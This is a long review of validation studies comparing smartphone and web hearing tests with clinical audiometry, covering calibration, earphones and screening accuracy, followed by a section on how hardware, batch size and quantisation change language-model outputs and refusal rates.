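By comparison, the choice of iPhone mattered little. Patel and colleagues connected the same Sennheiser earphones to three iPhone models and found differences of at most about 2 dB in maximum output. Differences between manufacturers can be larger. Kim and Han (2018), in *Sound pressure levels generated at risk volume steps of portable listening devices*, played music on six smartphones at the first volume step that each phone marks as risky. The level was 84.1 dBA on a Samsung and 92.4 on an LG. (The A means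 that the meter gives more weight to frequencies to which the ear is sensitive.)

The same volume setting can produce different sound levels. Fasanya (2025), in *Variable Earbud Output Across Various Devices*, connected the same earbuds to four devices and found that output at the same setting differed significantly between devices and between the left and right earbuds. Both studies concern listening to music, not the faint tones of a hearing test, but a wrong volume setting would shift the whole audiogram. App developers therefore fix the volume, usually at the maximum. Patel's app asks the user to turn it up, which works only if the user does so.

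### Wireless links, faint tones and fit

Wired earphones need to be calibrated together with the phone. According to *The Hearing Test App for Android Devices* (Masalski, 2024), wireless earphones contain their own digital-to-analogue converter, so one set of calibration values might work with any phone. Masalski, who developed and owns the app, was still investigating this. Bluetooth also compresses the sound, and different phones may compress it differently. *Optimized Active Noise Cancellation for Hearing Tests Using Auditory Masking Characteristics* (Cheng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found no distortion in a 250 Hz test tone, but it used only one compression method, so its results do not show how much a different one would matter.

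Consumer equipment reproduces very faint tones poorly. *Accuracy and Pitfalls in the Smartphone-Based Audiometry Examination* (Berampu, Adriztina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 17 validation studies, puts the usable range of the uHear app at roughly 15 to 100 dB and attributes the limit to noise, missing calibration and the 16-bit converter in Apple's devices. Sixteen bits cover about 96 dB between the strongest signal and the smallest step, so if the loudest tone is near 100 dB, few steps are left for the faintest tones. A listener with a threshold of 0 dB would appear to have one of 15 dB.

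Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with their wireless earphones, which could not reliably produce tones below 25 dB HL, so they recorded every lower threshold as 25. In a quiet room, the average error compared with a clinical test was only 1.1 dB, but this understates the error because most of the 50 participants heard well. A person who scored 5 in the clinic and 20 on the earphones was recorded as 25 both times, so the 15 dB difference was not counted. In a separate check on 16 people with mild to moderate hearing loss, the average error was 3.7 dB in the left ear and 2.8 dB in the right.

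With consumer headphones, a 10 dB increase in the signal may not produce a 10 dB increase in the sound. *A Tablet-Based Mobile Hearing Screening System for Preschoolers* compared three mid-range models with the TDH-39 and found this kind of nonlinear output at certain frequencies. The correction then depends on level as well as frequency, so one measured with a loud tone may be wrong for a faint one.

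The fit of an earphone adds error that measuring the hardware alone can't reveal. On a dummy head, Cheng and colleagues' wireless earphones matched clinical ones to within 1 dB at nearly every frequency, but in the 16 listeners, the average error at 8000 Hz was 7.2 dB. Some of this is ordinary response error. The researchers also point to how deep the earphone sits in the ear canal and how much sound leaks out around it.

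### Noise-cancelling earphones

A poor seal also lets outside noise in. Noise-cancelling earphones pick up this noise with microphones and play an inverted copy, which partly cancels it. Cancellation works best at low frequencies, typically below 2000 Hz. At higher frequencies the wavelengths are too short for the copy to line up well, so the earphone has to block the noise physically.

Cheng and colleagues tested their participants in steady noise at 65 dBA, near the top of the range they cite for everyday surroundings. The average error was 13.2 dB with noise cancellation off and 9.6 dB with the factory setting. It fell to 4.8 dB when the researchers used their own filters, which concentrate the cancellation on the band of noise around each test tone in turn. All these figures are probably too low because of the 25 dB floor. For example, if noise raises a threshold from 10 to 35 dB, the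 recorded error is 10 dB instead of 25 dB.

At 500, 1000, 4000 and 6000 Hz, results with the factory setting correlated slightly less with the clinical test than results with no cancellation. The researchers explain that a standard filter may not suit a particular ear, and that cancelling sound that arrives out of step can amplify the noise. Someone who switches on noise cancellation at home gets some protection on average, but not the 4.8 dB result, which required access to the earphone's chip. Traffic or voices might also be harder to cancel than the steady noise in this experiment.

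An app can instead monitor noise through the phone's microphone and warn the user. But Masalski notes that this reading is only approximate, because Android's specification covers levels from 72 to 102 dB SPL and a quiet room is far below that.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every threshold does not reliably correct for noise. In one study that Berampu and colleagues reviewed, researchers subtracted 25 dB from every uHear threshold, and the average difference from clinical audiometry was no longer significant. But noise hardly affects the result of a person with a true threshold of 50 dB HL, so the subtraction would lower it to about 25 dB HL, and that person might pass as having normal hearing.

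### Calibration by model and by ear

In at least ten of the 17 studies in that review, the researchers did not calibrate the phone and earphones or did not report doing so. Calibration is most accurate in a laboratory, with an ear simulator or a dummy head. Developers can measure one phone with its earphones and apply the values to every set of the same model. This assumes that the sets are alike and that users keep the original earphones. The values may also need revision. *Validity and reliability of an automatic audiometry application* (2025) found that thresholds measured with one headphone model were on average within 2 dB of conventional audiometry up to 4000 Hz, but recommended new calibration values for 6000 and 8000 Hz.

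The Hearing Test app calculates a reference level for each device model from calibrations by users. Masalski and colleagues estimated that this level has a standard error of 5.08 dB after 16 calibrations. Everyone with the same model shares the error. In the worked example, it would raise the probability of a wrong referral from 22% to 27% for a single test, and from 13% to 23% for the average of nine tests.

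Masalski and Morawski (2020), in *Worldwide Prevalence of Hearing Loss Among Smartphone Users*, collected 733,716 tests, all from phone models with stored calibration values. The app detected whether earphones were connected, and they excluded about one in eight completed tests because none were. The app could not identify the earphones, so it relied on users to confirm that they were using the bundled ones.

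Average thresholds still differed significantly between phone models. The researchers attribute this to the calibration, as there is little reason for owners of one model to hear much better than owners of another. Yet adjusting for phone model changed a country's average threshold by only −0.07 dB on average (standard deviation 0.96 dB between countries), because people in each country use many models, whose errors largely cancel out. The app may therefore be accurate enough to compare countries even if an individual user's result is 5 or 10 dB wrong.

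If an app has no calibration values for a phone model, the owner can ask a friend with normal hearing to calibrate that particular phone. This method, called biological calibration, assumes that the friend's threshold is 0 dB HL. Healthy young adults' thresholds vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 5 dB, and the friend's deviation shifts every later test result on the phone by the same amount. For example, if the friend's threshold is 10 dB HL, everyone else's hearing will appear 10 dB better than it is.

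Masalski ranks stored values for the phone model above calibration by a friend, but which is more accurate depends on how many people have contributed to the stored value. Masalski and colleagues put the error of a single biological calibration at 4.90 dB. A stored value based on 16 calibrations has a total error of about 6.5 dB, which combines 5.08 dB for the model with 4.03 dB for the individual phone. The stored value becomes more accurate than a single calibration only when the model error falls below roughly 2.8 dB, which takes more than 16 calibrations.

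Someone with a recent clinical audiogram can also calibrate the phone by entering the difference between that audiogram and the phone's results. Masalski estimates that later phone results would differ from a clinical test with a standard deviation of 10 dB, because the comparison depends on four separate measurements, each with a standard deviation of 5 dB. This method requires a clinic visit, so it is more useful for monitoring a known hearing loss than for discovering one.

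### Estimating the offset from loudness

Xu and Kollmeier (2026), in *Calibration offset estimation in mobile hearing tests via categorical loudness scaling*, propose a method that needs no second person or measuring device. The listener hears noises at different levels and rates each one on a scale from "not heard" to "too loud". If a phone plays 10 dB too loud, all the ratings shift by 10 dB, but the range between the faintest audible sound and an uncomfortable one stays the same width, and loudness grows just as steeply within it.

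A statistical model uses the width and the steepness to predict the level that the listener should call medium. If it predicts 75 dB but the listener calls the sound medium when the app shows 65 dB, the phone is probably playing 10 dB too loud.

The researchers have tried this only in a simulation. They took loudness ratings from 847 people with hearing loss, whose average age was 70, and added random offsets to them. The median error of the estimated offsets was about 5 dB when they used ratings at two frequencies, and 7.4 dB with one. An estimate this accurate would help with a completely unknown phone that might be 20 dB out. It would probably make the error worse for a phone whose model has accurate stored values, because a median error of 5 dB corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 dB, nearly twice the variation between phones of one model.

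Xu and Kollmeier also report that the method reduces calibration uncertainty by factors of 0.41 to 0.79. They define these factors as the spread of the estimated offsets divided by the spread of the true ones, a ratio that does not measure the error left after correction. By that definition, a method that gave every phone the same estimate would get a perfect score of zero.

Width and steepness predict the medium level poorly. The correlations were 0.32 at 1500 Hz and 0.24 at 4000 Hz, so they explain at most about a tenth of the variation between listeners. The method therefore comes close to assuming that everyone judges about the same level to be medium, much as biological calibration assumes that every healthy young adult has the same threshold. It also assumes one offset for all frequencies. No single correction would have worked for the substituted earphones that Patel and colleagues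 used, which were too loud at 500 Hz and too quiet at 4000 Hz.

### Digits in noise

Another approach is to choose a test that depends less on the absolute level. In a digits-in-noise test, the listener hears three spoken digits against background noise and enters them on a keypad. The result is the signal-to-noise ratio at which the listener can just recognise the digits. Digits at 55 dB in noise at 65 dB have a ratio of −10 dB. A phone that plays 10 dB too loud raises them to 65 dB and 75 dB, so the ratio is still −10 dB.

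*Arabic Digits-in-Noise Tests* (Shehabi, Plack and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the test that runs in a web browser. The listener first adjusts the volume until a quiet phrase is clear and a phrase 25 dB louder is not uncomfortable, because the speech-to-noise ratio is informative only if the listener can hear the speech and the earphones do not distort it. The software then raises the noise relative to the speech after two correct answers, lowers it after a mistake, and averages the ratios at the last four points where the direction changed.

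In an earlier comparison of 52 listeners with normal hearing, results at home were only about 0.5 dB worse than in the laboratory, even though the listeners used their own equipment with uncalibrated earphones. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Half a decibel matters more here than it would in an audiogram, however, because the listeners' results had a standard deviation of only about 1 dB.

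The 2025 study tested 155 people in a clinic with two versions of the test. In the first, both ears received the same sound. In the second, the software inverted the digits' sound wave in one ear but left the noise unchanged. A listener with two good ears can use the mismatch to pick the digits out of the noise, while someone with one poor ear benefits less. At one cut-off, the inverted version detected an average loss above 25 dB HL in the poorer ear with 79% sensitivity and 76% specificity. The ordinary version had similar sensitivity (78%) but only 62% specificity. The inverted version requires the two channels to stay separate, because on a phone set to mono the digits would cancel out and leave only noise.

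Shehabi and colleagues had not yet adjusted the recordings to make all the digits equally easy to understand, so a finished version of the test may do better. Results also worsened by about 0.5 dB per decade of age, regardless of hearing loss, which could cause false alarms in older people.

A ratio of digits to noise that is unaffected by the phone's level can also be unaffected by some kinds of hearing loss. A blockage in both ears that makes everything 30 dB quieter reduces the digits and the noise equally, just as a quiet phone would. The listener turns up the volume at the start and may then pass the test.

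## Trials of hearing apps against clinical audiometry

Measuring a phone's output shows how loud its tones are, but an app's result also depends on the room, the fit of the earphones and the listener's attention. To measure the combined error, researchers give the same people an app test and a clinical test and compare the results. Few apps have gone through such a trial. *Validated Smartphone-Based Apps for Ear and Hearing Assessments* (Bright and Pallawela, 2016) found 30 apps in the app stores, of which only five had appeared in published validation studies. One of the five was a tool for looking into the ear. *Development and Validation of a Self-Administered Online Hearing Test* (Vercammen and Strelcyk, 2025) cites a 2021 review that could link only 7 of 44 apps to a validation study, and a 2022 review of 187 apps and websites, in which 12% had a peer-reviewed evaluation and 7% counted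 as reliable and accurate.

Two clinical tests of the same ear differ with a standard deviation of about 6 dB at each frequency, so even an app as good as a clinical test would differ from the clinic's results by that much.

### Fixed hardware

At its launch in 2024, Apple's Hearing Test worked only with the AirPods Pro 2, connected to an iPhone or iPad. Apple's *Using AirPods Pro 2 with iPhone and iPad* (2024) describes how the software checks for obstructions in the earphones' microphones and speakers while they are in their case. The software then checks the fit and the room noise, and it pauses the test if the noise rises later. The first tones follow a fixed rule, much as in a clinic. After that, the software treats the audiogram as a continuous curve and plays whichever tone, at any frequency and level, should most reduce the uncertainty about the curve.

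In the validation trial, 201 adults with an average age of 58 took this test and an audiologist's test at a clinic, in random order. About six in ten had some hearing loss. An audiologist had first examined their ears to rule out blocked ear canals and conductive hearing loss, which arises in the outer or middle ear.

Apple compared the average of the thresholds at 500, 1000, 2000 and 4000 Hz. The median absolute difference between the two tests was 1.81 dB, and the difference was within 5 dB for 88.5% of ears and within 10 dB for 98.4%. Two clinical tests would agree about as closely. If errors at the four frequencies are independent, averaging halves the 6 dB to 3 dB, which corresponds to a median absolute difference of about 2 dB.

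A median does not show the worst cases. For one participant, who responded erratically, the app's averages over eight frequencies were 37.6 dB HL for the left ear and 21.9 for the right, while the audiologist had measured 65.0 and 73.2. The app's result put the right ear, which had a severe loss, in the range that Apple classes as no impairment. Apple kept this participant in the analysis, but one such person in 200 hardly changes a median.

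A hearing app can be inaccurate even when every patient uses the same hardware. In *Assessing the accuracy and reliability of application-based audiometry for hearing evaluation* (2024), Lee, Seo and colleagues tested 70 patients with an app called Care 4 Ear, always on the same model of iPad with Apple's EarPods. The patients sat in a quiet office, a coordinator guided them, and the app ran only when the noise was below 40 dB. The app's average thresholds were 16.7 dB lower than the clinic's, which made the patients' hearing look much better than it was. The error grew from 4.8 dB at 250 Hz to 27.5 dB at 8000 Hz.

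Lee and colleagues nevertheless report a strong correlation between the two tests (0.83 in their results but 0.69 in their abstract). Correlation measures whether people with higher thresholds on one test also have higher thresholds on the other, so an app that read exactly 17 dB too low for everyone would still have a correlation of 1.

The app assigned the correct hearing grade to 97.4% of ears with thresholds below 35 dB HL, but to only 22.2% (8 of 36) of those between 35 and 64 dB HL. The high figure for good ears is weak evidence of accuracy, since an app that reported perfect hearing for everyone would score 100% on them. The app also understated the loss in the worse ear of patients with one good ear by about 28 dB. The good ear may have picked up some of the loud tones meant for the bad one, which clinics prevent by playing noise into the good ear.

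### Phones with stored calibration values

Android phones come from many manufacturers, so no company controls the whole set-up as Apple does. In their 2018 trial, Masalski and colleagues tested whether stored reference levels for each phone model could make up for this. They recruited 70 clinic patients, on average 36 years old, who used their own phones and the headphones that came with them. Another 12 patients were willing to take part, but the app had no reference levels for their phones.

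Both tests took place in a sound booth, where an audiologist prevented obvious mistakes such as swapping the headphones or skipping a frequency. The phone's thresholds differed from the clinical ones by 2.6 dB on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 dB, and 89% were within 10 dB of them. The researchers had predicted a standard deviation of 8.42 dB from their earlier calibration data, so the result supports their estimates of the separate errors. At 1000 Hz, 97% of thresholds were within 10 dB, but at 8000 Hz only 74% were. The researchers suspect that the weaker agreement at 8000 Hz comes from the survey that supplied their values for normal hearing, because published averages for young adults differ considerably.

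*Impact of Occupational Noise Exposure on Physical and Mental Health*, a 2026 study of water pumping station operators in Lebanon, cited the 2.6 dB and the 89% as evidence that the Hearing Test app's test is valid, but ran the app on different equipment, a Tecno phone with Havit headphones. The researchers did calibrate their phone with the help of a person with normal hearing, though how much that helps depends on how they did it. Earlier work that Masalski and colleagues cite found a standard deviation of about 7 to 8 dB when a clinic had verified the helper's hearing, and 10.66 dB after a single calibration in uncontrolled conditions.

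### Four apps in hospital and at home

For *A Multicenter Validity Study of Four Smartphone Hearing Test Apps*, Swords, Twumasi and colleagues (2024) recruited people who were having clinical audiometry at four British hospitals. They randomly assigned each patient to one of two apps for their type of phone, iPhone or Android, and gave everyone the same earbuds, which cost about £2. The patients used the app once in a sound-treated room at the hospital and were supposed to use it three more times at home over the following week. Of the 156 who agreed to take part, 139 sent in at least one result and 65 sent in all four.

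The researchers averaged the thresholds at five frequencies, including 8000 Hz, and compared them with the clinic's.

| App | Home averages within 10 dB of the clinic | Correlation, home and clinic | Correlation, home and hospital app tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Hearing Test (iPhone) | 74% | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Hearing Test and Ear Age Test (iPhone) | 61% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Eartone Hearing Test (Android) | 40% | 0.69 | 0.93 |
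| Hearing Test (Android) | 75% | 0.83 | 0.92 |

For every app, home results correlated more closely with the same app's hospital results than with clinical audiometry. The app with the highest correlation between home and hospital results was also the least accurate. Faulty calibration would produce this pattern, because the same phone and earbuds would introduce the same error in both places.

The apps tended to overstate hearing loss, particularly at low frequencies, both at home and in the sound-treated room. Because noise at home can't explain the results from the sound-treated room, the researchers also point to the earbuds. Three of the apps tested the right ear first, and right ears scored slightly better than left ones, perhaps because people were getting tired.

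The app's results correlated more strongly with clinical audiometry when patients used it at home (0.68) than in the hospital (0.56). Swords and colleagues attribute this to practice, since patients first used the app in the hospital. The home correlation may also be higher because it uses the average of up to three tests, which reduces random error. It also covers only 193 ears, compared with 276 in the hospital, and people who struggled with the app may have been less likely to send in results from home.

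Mui, Swanepoel and colleagues, in *Validating Smartphone-Based and Web-Based Applications for Remote Hearing Assessment* (2025), found a bigger difference between the two settings. Sixty adults used three apps in a laboratory and repeated the tests at home the next day. The intraclass correlation between laboratory and home results (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.54 to 0.95 above 1000 Hz but only 0.20 to 0.51 below 500 Hz, where household noise is hardest to block. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because the correlation can also be low when participants have similar thresholds, as they often do at low frequencies.

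### The same app with different earphones

Trials that supply one earphone model can't show what happens when users choose their own. In a 2018 experiment, 22 adults tried two iPhone apps with earbuds, on-ear headphones and over-ear headphones. The uHear app matched clinical thresholds from 1000 to 6000 Hz with Apple's standard earbuds. The uHearingTest app matched them with the on-ear headphones, and only at 2000, 4000 and 8000 Hz. A user who had read that either type of earphone was accurate could easily have used it with the wrong app. These matches are weak evidence of accuracy, because they mean only that the differences were not statistically significant in a sample of 44 ears.

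Professional headphones don't solve the problem either. Vercammen and Strelcyk describe a trial of the Mimi app in which 75 adults used an iPhone with one of two audiometric headphones, the Sennheiser HDA200 or HDA300. At 2000 Hz, the app's results differed from clinical audiometry by an average of 9.4 dB with the HDA200 and 14.8 dB with the HDA300. At 500 Hz, the average differences were 21.1 dB and 17.4 dB, respectively. Almost a third of participants got an inconclusive or incomplete result in at least one ear.

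### A web test in Belgian homes

Vercammen and Strelcyk, who work for the hearing-aid manufacturer Sonova, developed a hearing test that runs in a web browser and takes about three minutes. Users enter their age group, answer three questions about their hearing, and turn down four tones, two in each ear, to the quietest level they can hear. The software adjusts these thresholds based on the answers, compares them with 1,100 typical audiograms for the user's age group, and reports the most probable one. The result therefore depends partly on how well people of the user's age usually hear.

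Student hearing-care providers visited 156 adults at home. The participants took the test without help, and the students then measured their hearing with a portable clinical audiometer. Participants did not need to have healthy ears. The equipment varied less than in ordinary use because the students brought it, using one of three computers and always the same model of Sennheiser headphones. Nobody had calibrated these set-ups, and the developers had not included this headphone model in their measurements. The trial therefore shows how the test performs on a few unfamiliar set-ups, but not across the range of equipment that users might own.

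Twenty-three participants, or 15%, had an average loss above 35 dB HL in at least one ear. The test flagged 19 of them, a sensitivity of 0.83, and cleared 125 of the other 133, a specificity of 0.94. Because so few participants had hearing loss, the sensitivity is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.96).

The estimated audiograms were much less accurate. Depending on the ear and frequency, thresholds were on average 2.1 to 12.4 dB too high, and the differences from the clinical thresholds had an average standard deviation of 14.8 dB. More of this spread probably comes from estimating a whole audiogram from four tones than from varied devices and earphones. When the developers built the test, 251 people used their own equipment, and the expected standard deviation was almost the same, at 15.0 dB. If varied equipment were the main cause, the Belgian trial should have had a much smaller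 spread, though the two groups also differed in age and hearing.

The web test's 14.8 dB also can't be compared directly with Apple's 1.81 dB, because Apple's figure is a median for an average of four frequencies, while the web test's is a standard deviation for single frequencies. If the errors that Vercammen and Strelcyk report at Apple's four frequencies follow a bell curve, the web test's median absolute difference for the same average would be roughly 9 to 11 dB, depending on how far errors at different frequencies cancel out. That is still five or six times Apple's figure, but Apple tested screened volunteers in a clinic on its own hardware.

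### How often a positive result is right

Of the 27 people whom the web test flagged, 19 had a hearing loss, a positive predictive value of 70%. Calculating from the test's sensitivity and specificity gives about the same value if 150 of every 1,000 people have a loss. The test then flags about 125 of those 150 and 51 of the other 850, so 71% of positive results are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 have a loss, it flags about 42 of them and 57 of the others, and the positive predictive value falls to 42%.

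The lower prevalence could well apply to an app's users, since Vercammen and Strelcyk cite WHO data in which 45% of the people who take online hearing tests are under 30. When losses are this rare, the predictive value of a fail also depends heavily on the specificity, which could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. Across that range, at 5% prevalence, between 28% and 69% of the people who fail the test would have a loss by this definition. A pass is far more dependable, because about 99% of the people who pass would have no such loss.

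In the group that Vercammen and Strelcyk used to develop the test, 58% had a loss and the predictive value was 91%.

### Pooled results

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Audiometry for Hearing Loss Detection* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) combined 25 studies with 4,470 patients. Apps that play tones had a pooled sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%. Both were 95% in studies that used a soundproof booth, compared with 87% and 91% in studies without one. Headphones gave a higher sensitivity than earphones (91% compared with 80%) but a lower specificity (89% compared with 97%). Sensitivity was only 77% for older people, among whom hearing loss is most common.

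These comparisons are between different studies, so the booth may not have caused the better results. Studies with a booth may also have had better headphones or more cooperative patients. Most of the 25 studies didn't describe how they calibrated the equipment. A user can't learn from the pooled figures what to expect from a particular app on a particular phone, because the figures average over apps, earphones and definitions of hearing loss.

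*The Accuracy of Self-Administered Web- and App-Based Tools for Audiometric Tests* (Hassan, Wiil and Ebrahimi, 2025) covers 12 studies but does not pool their results. Sensitivity ranged from 18% to 100% and specificity from 35.5% to 99.1%. Results also varied between studies of the same app. uHear had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 99% on an iPad mini, but 91% and 78% on iPhones with Apple earbuds. Mimi, tested with Apple earbuds on both devices, had a sensitivity of 97% on iPhones and between 18% and 80% on an iPad. The uHear studies also used different thresholds for hearing loss, 25 dB on the iPad mini and 20 dB on the iPhones, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference.

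Hassan and colleagues had concerns about bias in 11 of the 12 studies. They describe two products, SHOEBOX and Screenout, as consistently accurate across settings, but their tables list only one study of each. In the SHOEBOX study, SHOEBOX had an accuracy of 94%, compared with 36% and 14% for two consumer apps. The review defines accuracy as the share of tests in which the app and the clinic agree on whether there is a loss. The study had 21 participants with normal hearing and 18 with a loss, according to a summary in the trade publication ENTtoday, and tossing a coin would have been right about half the time. Since 14% is well below that, it probably measures something stricter, such as how many thresholds came close to the clinic's.

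### Why poor thresholds can still give good screening

A screening test only has to put people on the correct side of a cutoff, and most people are far from it. Suppose the cutoff is 35 dB HL and an app's error has a standard deviation of 10 dB. A listener with a true average of 10 dB HL gets a wrong referral only if the error exceeds 25 dB, which happens less than 1% of the time. The app is equally unlikely to miss a listener at 60 dB HL, but it misses one at 40 dB HL about 31% of the time.

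Sensitivity and specificity depend on whom the researchers recruit. The SHOEBOX study compared a group with normal hearing, whose average age was 31, with a hearing-impaired group whose average age was 66. Comparing such different groups leaves out many borderline cases. Apple's results show the same effect in an accurate test. The app and the audiologist assigned different grades of hearing loss to 27 of 198 people, but they disagreed about whether there was any loss for only four.

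A consistent error does little harm to screening if the developers choose a cut-off that suits it. The web test averages its estimates for both ears at 4000 and 6000 Hz and refers anyone above 47.6 dB HL, which the developers chose because it worked best on their first 251 participants. The cut-off therefore already allows for estimates that run high, as long as they do so in the same way for later users. Lee and colleagues' app might likewise have screened better with a cut-off about 17 dB lower. However, averaging both ears can hide a hearing loss in one of them, and three of the four people whom the web test missed had much better hearing in one ear than in the other.

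A constant offset is also acceptable when an app monitors the same person over time, as long as the phone and earphones stay the same. Swords and colleagues consider their apps better suited to this than to measuring absolute thresholds. An offset matters more when fitting hearing aids, because the audiogram determines how much they amplify each frequency. Vercammen and Strelcyk would use their estimated audiogram only for a preliminary setting, and then measure the patient's hearing again through the aids.

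### From the booth to the home

Good agreement in a booth shows that the app's procedure works and that its calibration suits the equipment in the trial. An app that fails in quiet conditions, as Care 4 Ear did in a quiet office, is unlikely to do better in a noisier room. Even when an app succeeds in a booth, users at home still face errors that the trial was designed to prevent. In the Belgian homes, where nobody was helping, a participant aged 18 to 29 with normal hearing entered an age of 70 to 79 and rated their hearing as poor, and the software referred them for a hearing loss they did not have. In the trial by Masalski and colleagues, an audiologist was in the booth to catch such mistakes.

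Screening participants also changes what a result means. A home user whose ear is blocked by wax may get an accurate threshold of 40 dB HL from an app and take the hearing loss for permanent damage. Apple's volunteers could not make that mistake because an audiologist had looked in their ears.

There is still little evidence from homes. An independent evaluation, *Apple hearing test feature for the AirPods Pro 2*, tested 25 adults outside a booth, but in a quiet room at a university clinic. *Test–Retest Reliability and Preliminary Validation of Smartphone-Based Threshold and Categorical loudness Measures* (Xu, Schell-Majoor and Kollmeier, 2026) compared homes with a laboratory, but all 15 participants were young adults with normal hearing.

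Swords and colleagues suggest a better design for the next trial, in which everyone practises first and then takes three tests in a booth and three at home, in random order. Researchers would also need to report the average difference in decibels between the booth and home results, which a correlation does not show, and could then compare it with an equivalence margin chosen beforehand. The result would still apply only to the earphones used in the trial.

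## Experiments on AI models: hardware and numerical precision

Trials of hearing apps compare one person's results on two instruments. Researchers can run a similar comparison on a language model by keeping the weights and prompts fixed and changing only the hardware or numerical precision. A model doesn't tire or improve with practice between tests, so any difference in its answers comes from the new configuration or from chance.

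### Why the same weights can give different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice, the text can change from one machine to another, because computers round numbers. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what happens when a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

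- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 is 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because 1.0016 rounds down to 1, and so does 1.0027.

The exact answer is 1.0043. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

A model adds up enormous numbers of products to get each score. Chips do this in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work, and how many requests they process in one batch.

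Most of these rounding errors have no effect on the text because one token is much more probable than the rest. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so one changed word can make the rest of the answer completely different.

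Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly. They ran the same questions 50 times alongside varying other requests, using four models with 8 to 12 billion weights and four types of chip, one of them from Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, but those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The reason is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is:

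p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

If rounding raises the difference between the scores by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Switching machines is therefore unlikely to change a model's answer to a prompt it almost always refuses, but could easily change the answer when refusing and complying are about equally probable.

Fu and colleagues found that the variation was similar for all the models and chips they tested. It grew with batch size in their tests, but Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, so testers can't assume that either large or small batches give more stable results.

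### Accuracy across twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. All the tests used greedy decoding.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 pp across set-ups, so the gap between the most and least accurate set-ups was larger than that. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

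However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points (pp). On MATH500, a larger test, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 pp. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, it was below 2 pp on both tests. In FP32, the reasoning model's spread fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 pp on MATH500, but FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16.

Averaging over more answers also reduces the variation between set-ups. At a temperature of 0.7, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation between set-ups of 1.7 percentage points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 percentage points with 64. The differences between machines therefore behave largely like the random error in a hearing test.

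Differences caused by hardware, unlike random error in a hearing test, may not show up when the tester repeats the test. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) generated 100 answers twice with the same weights on the same computer and got identical text every time. A tester might conclude that the result has no random error, even though a different chip would have produced different answers.

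### Batch size and refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batch size affects refusals as well as mathematics. In the first experiment, three models with 1 to 3 billion weights answered the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32 at temperature zero. Automatic scoring found a changed result for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the general knowledge and reasoning prompts. Kadadekar then checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found that 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring artefacts, such as refusals worded differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

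Across 15 models, the share of safety results that changed ranged from zero to 2.39%, again by automatic scoring. More of these changes were towards refusal (159) than compliance (81). A separate experiment found no overall effect from which other requests were in the batch. A small effect remains possible, because the experiment could detect only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and 28 of the 31 results that changed in a clear direction became less safe.

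Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose results had changed before. With the standard serving software, 22 changed again, but none did with a version that does the arithmetic the same way whatever the batch size. On this equipment, at least, the order of the calculations caused the changes, and an operator can prevent them.

### How quantisation rounds the weights

Unlike batching, which affects only how a computer adds numbers up, quantisation changes the weights themselves. Suppose the weights in one small group range from −0.70 to 0.80. Four bits can represent 16 values, which the software spaces evenly across the range, 0.1 apart. It then rounds each weight to the nearest value, so 0.234 becomes 0.2 and −0.48 becomes −0.5. The error is at most 0.05. Eight bits can represent 256 values, about 0.006 apart, which reduces the largest error to about 0.003.

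The software also has to store the range of each group. In Kaya's main 4-bit format, this adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5. Labels can understate the true figure by more than this. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files of several builds (specific quantised versions of a model) and found that two "3-bit" builds used 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

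A quantised build contains the same rounding errors every time it runs, on every machine. Like a device offset in a phone, quantisation could therefore shift the refusal rate for everyone who uses the build.

### Changed answers and changed rates

Kaya tested this by giving the same prompts to three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, and to their quantised copies. A judge model classified each answer by whether it complied with the request.

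Kaya used 8-bit copies as a control because their rounding errors are too small to noticeably affect general ability. In one test of 562 harmful requests, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit answers were identical to the original model's, depending on the model. The judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. But about as many answers became harmful as stopped being harmful, so the overall rate moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which is within the range expected from chance.

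At 4 bits, the labels changed about twice as often. For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models, they changed on 104 of the 562 prompts (18.5%), with 52 changes in each direction, so the rate of harmful answers stayed the same. Two runs of the original Llama model with random sampling disagreed about as often, on 18.9% of prompts.

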